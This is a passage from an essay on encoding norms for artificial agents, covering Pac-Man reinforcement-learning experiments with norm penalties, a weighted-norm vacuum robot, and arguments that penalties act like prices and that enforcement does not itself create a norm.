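The hungry norm is an achievement obligation and conflicts with the vegan norm. The duty to stop is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

The researchers trained agents with two standard learning methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). To choose penalties, they tried 100 settings between 50 and 5,000 for each set of norms. They then trained 20 agents with the chosen penalties and had each play 10,000 games. The table gives the averages for the method used in the search. For comparison, agents trained without any norms scored about 1,490 to 1,500.

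| Norms | Method | Violations per game without penalties | Violations per game with penalties | Score with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | 3.71 | 0.009 | 869 |
| Vegan, blue exception | DQN | 1.85 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| Hungry | PPO | 0.73 | 0.056 | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | Hungry 0.73; vegan 3.64 | Hungry 0.036; vegan 1.03 | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and stop | PPO | Hungry 0.73; vegan 3.64; stop 3.39 | Hungry 0.033; vegan 1.10; stop 0.003 | 1,030 |

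The conflict between the hungry and vegan norms shows that penalties can produce fairly subtle behaviour. The hungry norm, which requires eating at least one ghost, had priority, and the PPO agents ate little more than that. DQN agents did much worse, breaking the hungry norm in 41% of games and winning only 18%.

Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of a list of its features. These agents learned the vegan norm, with and without the exception, and the hungry norm by itself. Training failed for the other combinations, which the researchers attribute to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and being penalised for it. In every experiment, the software received correct information, such as which ghost the player had eaten. Outside a game, a program might have to extract this information from images, and its mistakes would cause missed or unwarranted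 penalties.

### Penalties as prices

For the vegan norm, larger penalties reduced violations and the score until they levelled off. The agent weighs what it gains by eating a ghost against what it loses. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe their non-regimented sanctions as "essentially like fines or taxes", but people who pay tax on petrol have done nothing wrong.

A fine and a tax are identical to the agent. Suppose the merchant loses 100 points whenever it extracts wood. The wood is worth 103.1 points, so the merchant's best plan is to take it and lose the 100 points. A designer could have intended the loss as a fine for breaking a ban or as a tax on timber, but the reward function and the merchant's best plan are the same in both cases. Raising the amount to 1,000 would stop the merchant whether it was meant as a fine or a tax.

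*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) gives a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot norms written in LTL, each with a weight. The duty to keep the rooms clean has a weight of 1, the rule against interrupting people 5, the rule against getting damaged 200, and the rule against letting people get hurt 40,000. At every step the robot can suspend a norm, which incurs a cost proportional to the norm's weight, and the automaton for that norm then ignores the step. Kasenberg and Scheutz intend this for cases where the robot cannot obey every norm, and it is a sensible way to choose which one to suspend. But the cost would be the same if the weights were fees for optional services.

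A strict ranking would prevent agents from violating a more important norm to satisfy a less important one. But if avoiding collisions had absolute priority, a self-driving car would never leave the garage, since any journey carries some risk. The Pac-Man researchers therefore accept slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lesser one.

What designers do can still show whether a penalty is a fine or a price. A government may be content if drivers buy as much petrol as before and pay the tax, whereas a regulator has reason to raise fines that companies treat as a business expense. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler chose their penalties as the regulator would. They judged each setting by a measure that counted violations separately from the score, so an agent could not make up for eating ghosts by incurring the penalty. That measure already contained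 the norm, and the norm guided the choice of penalty.

### Norms that nobody enforces

Enforcement does not make a formula into a norm. A company that secretly collects an address breaks the Privacy Act even if it escapes punishment, and a regulator that doesn't notice has failed to enforce the Act. If the police stop enforcing a law, people may rightly call it a dead letter, but a court can still apply it until the legislature repeals it.

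The formal definitions follow this order. In the normative update, Alechina and colleagues first define when a state violates a norm, using only physical facts and the norm's condition, content and deadline. They then define enforcement as making the sanction true in exactly those states. A run can therefore contain a violation before anyone has added a sanction. Calling a penalty "unwarranted" also makes sense only if violating the norm does not depend on being punished.

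Enforcement is also not enough to create a norm. A gang that smashes the windows of every shop that does not pay on Friday punishes violations of a formula as reliably as any court does. Its threat does not give the shopkeepers a duty to pay, although it gives them a reason to.

Enforcement connects the formula to what people or machines do. A guard changes which runs can happen, and a penalty changes which runs are worthwhile. A formula used this way is not a forecast, because a violation calls for a response to the violator rather than a better formula. This supports the reply that LTL formulas can serve as standards. But the enforcer needs to know which formula to enforce, and only the Privacy Act can settle that. If the legislature repealed the Act and nobody told the people who run the guard, the guard would go on blocking collections that were no longer illegal.
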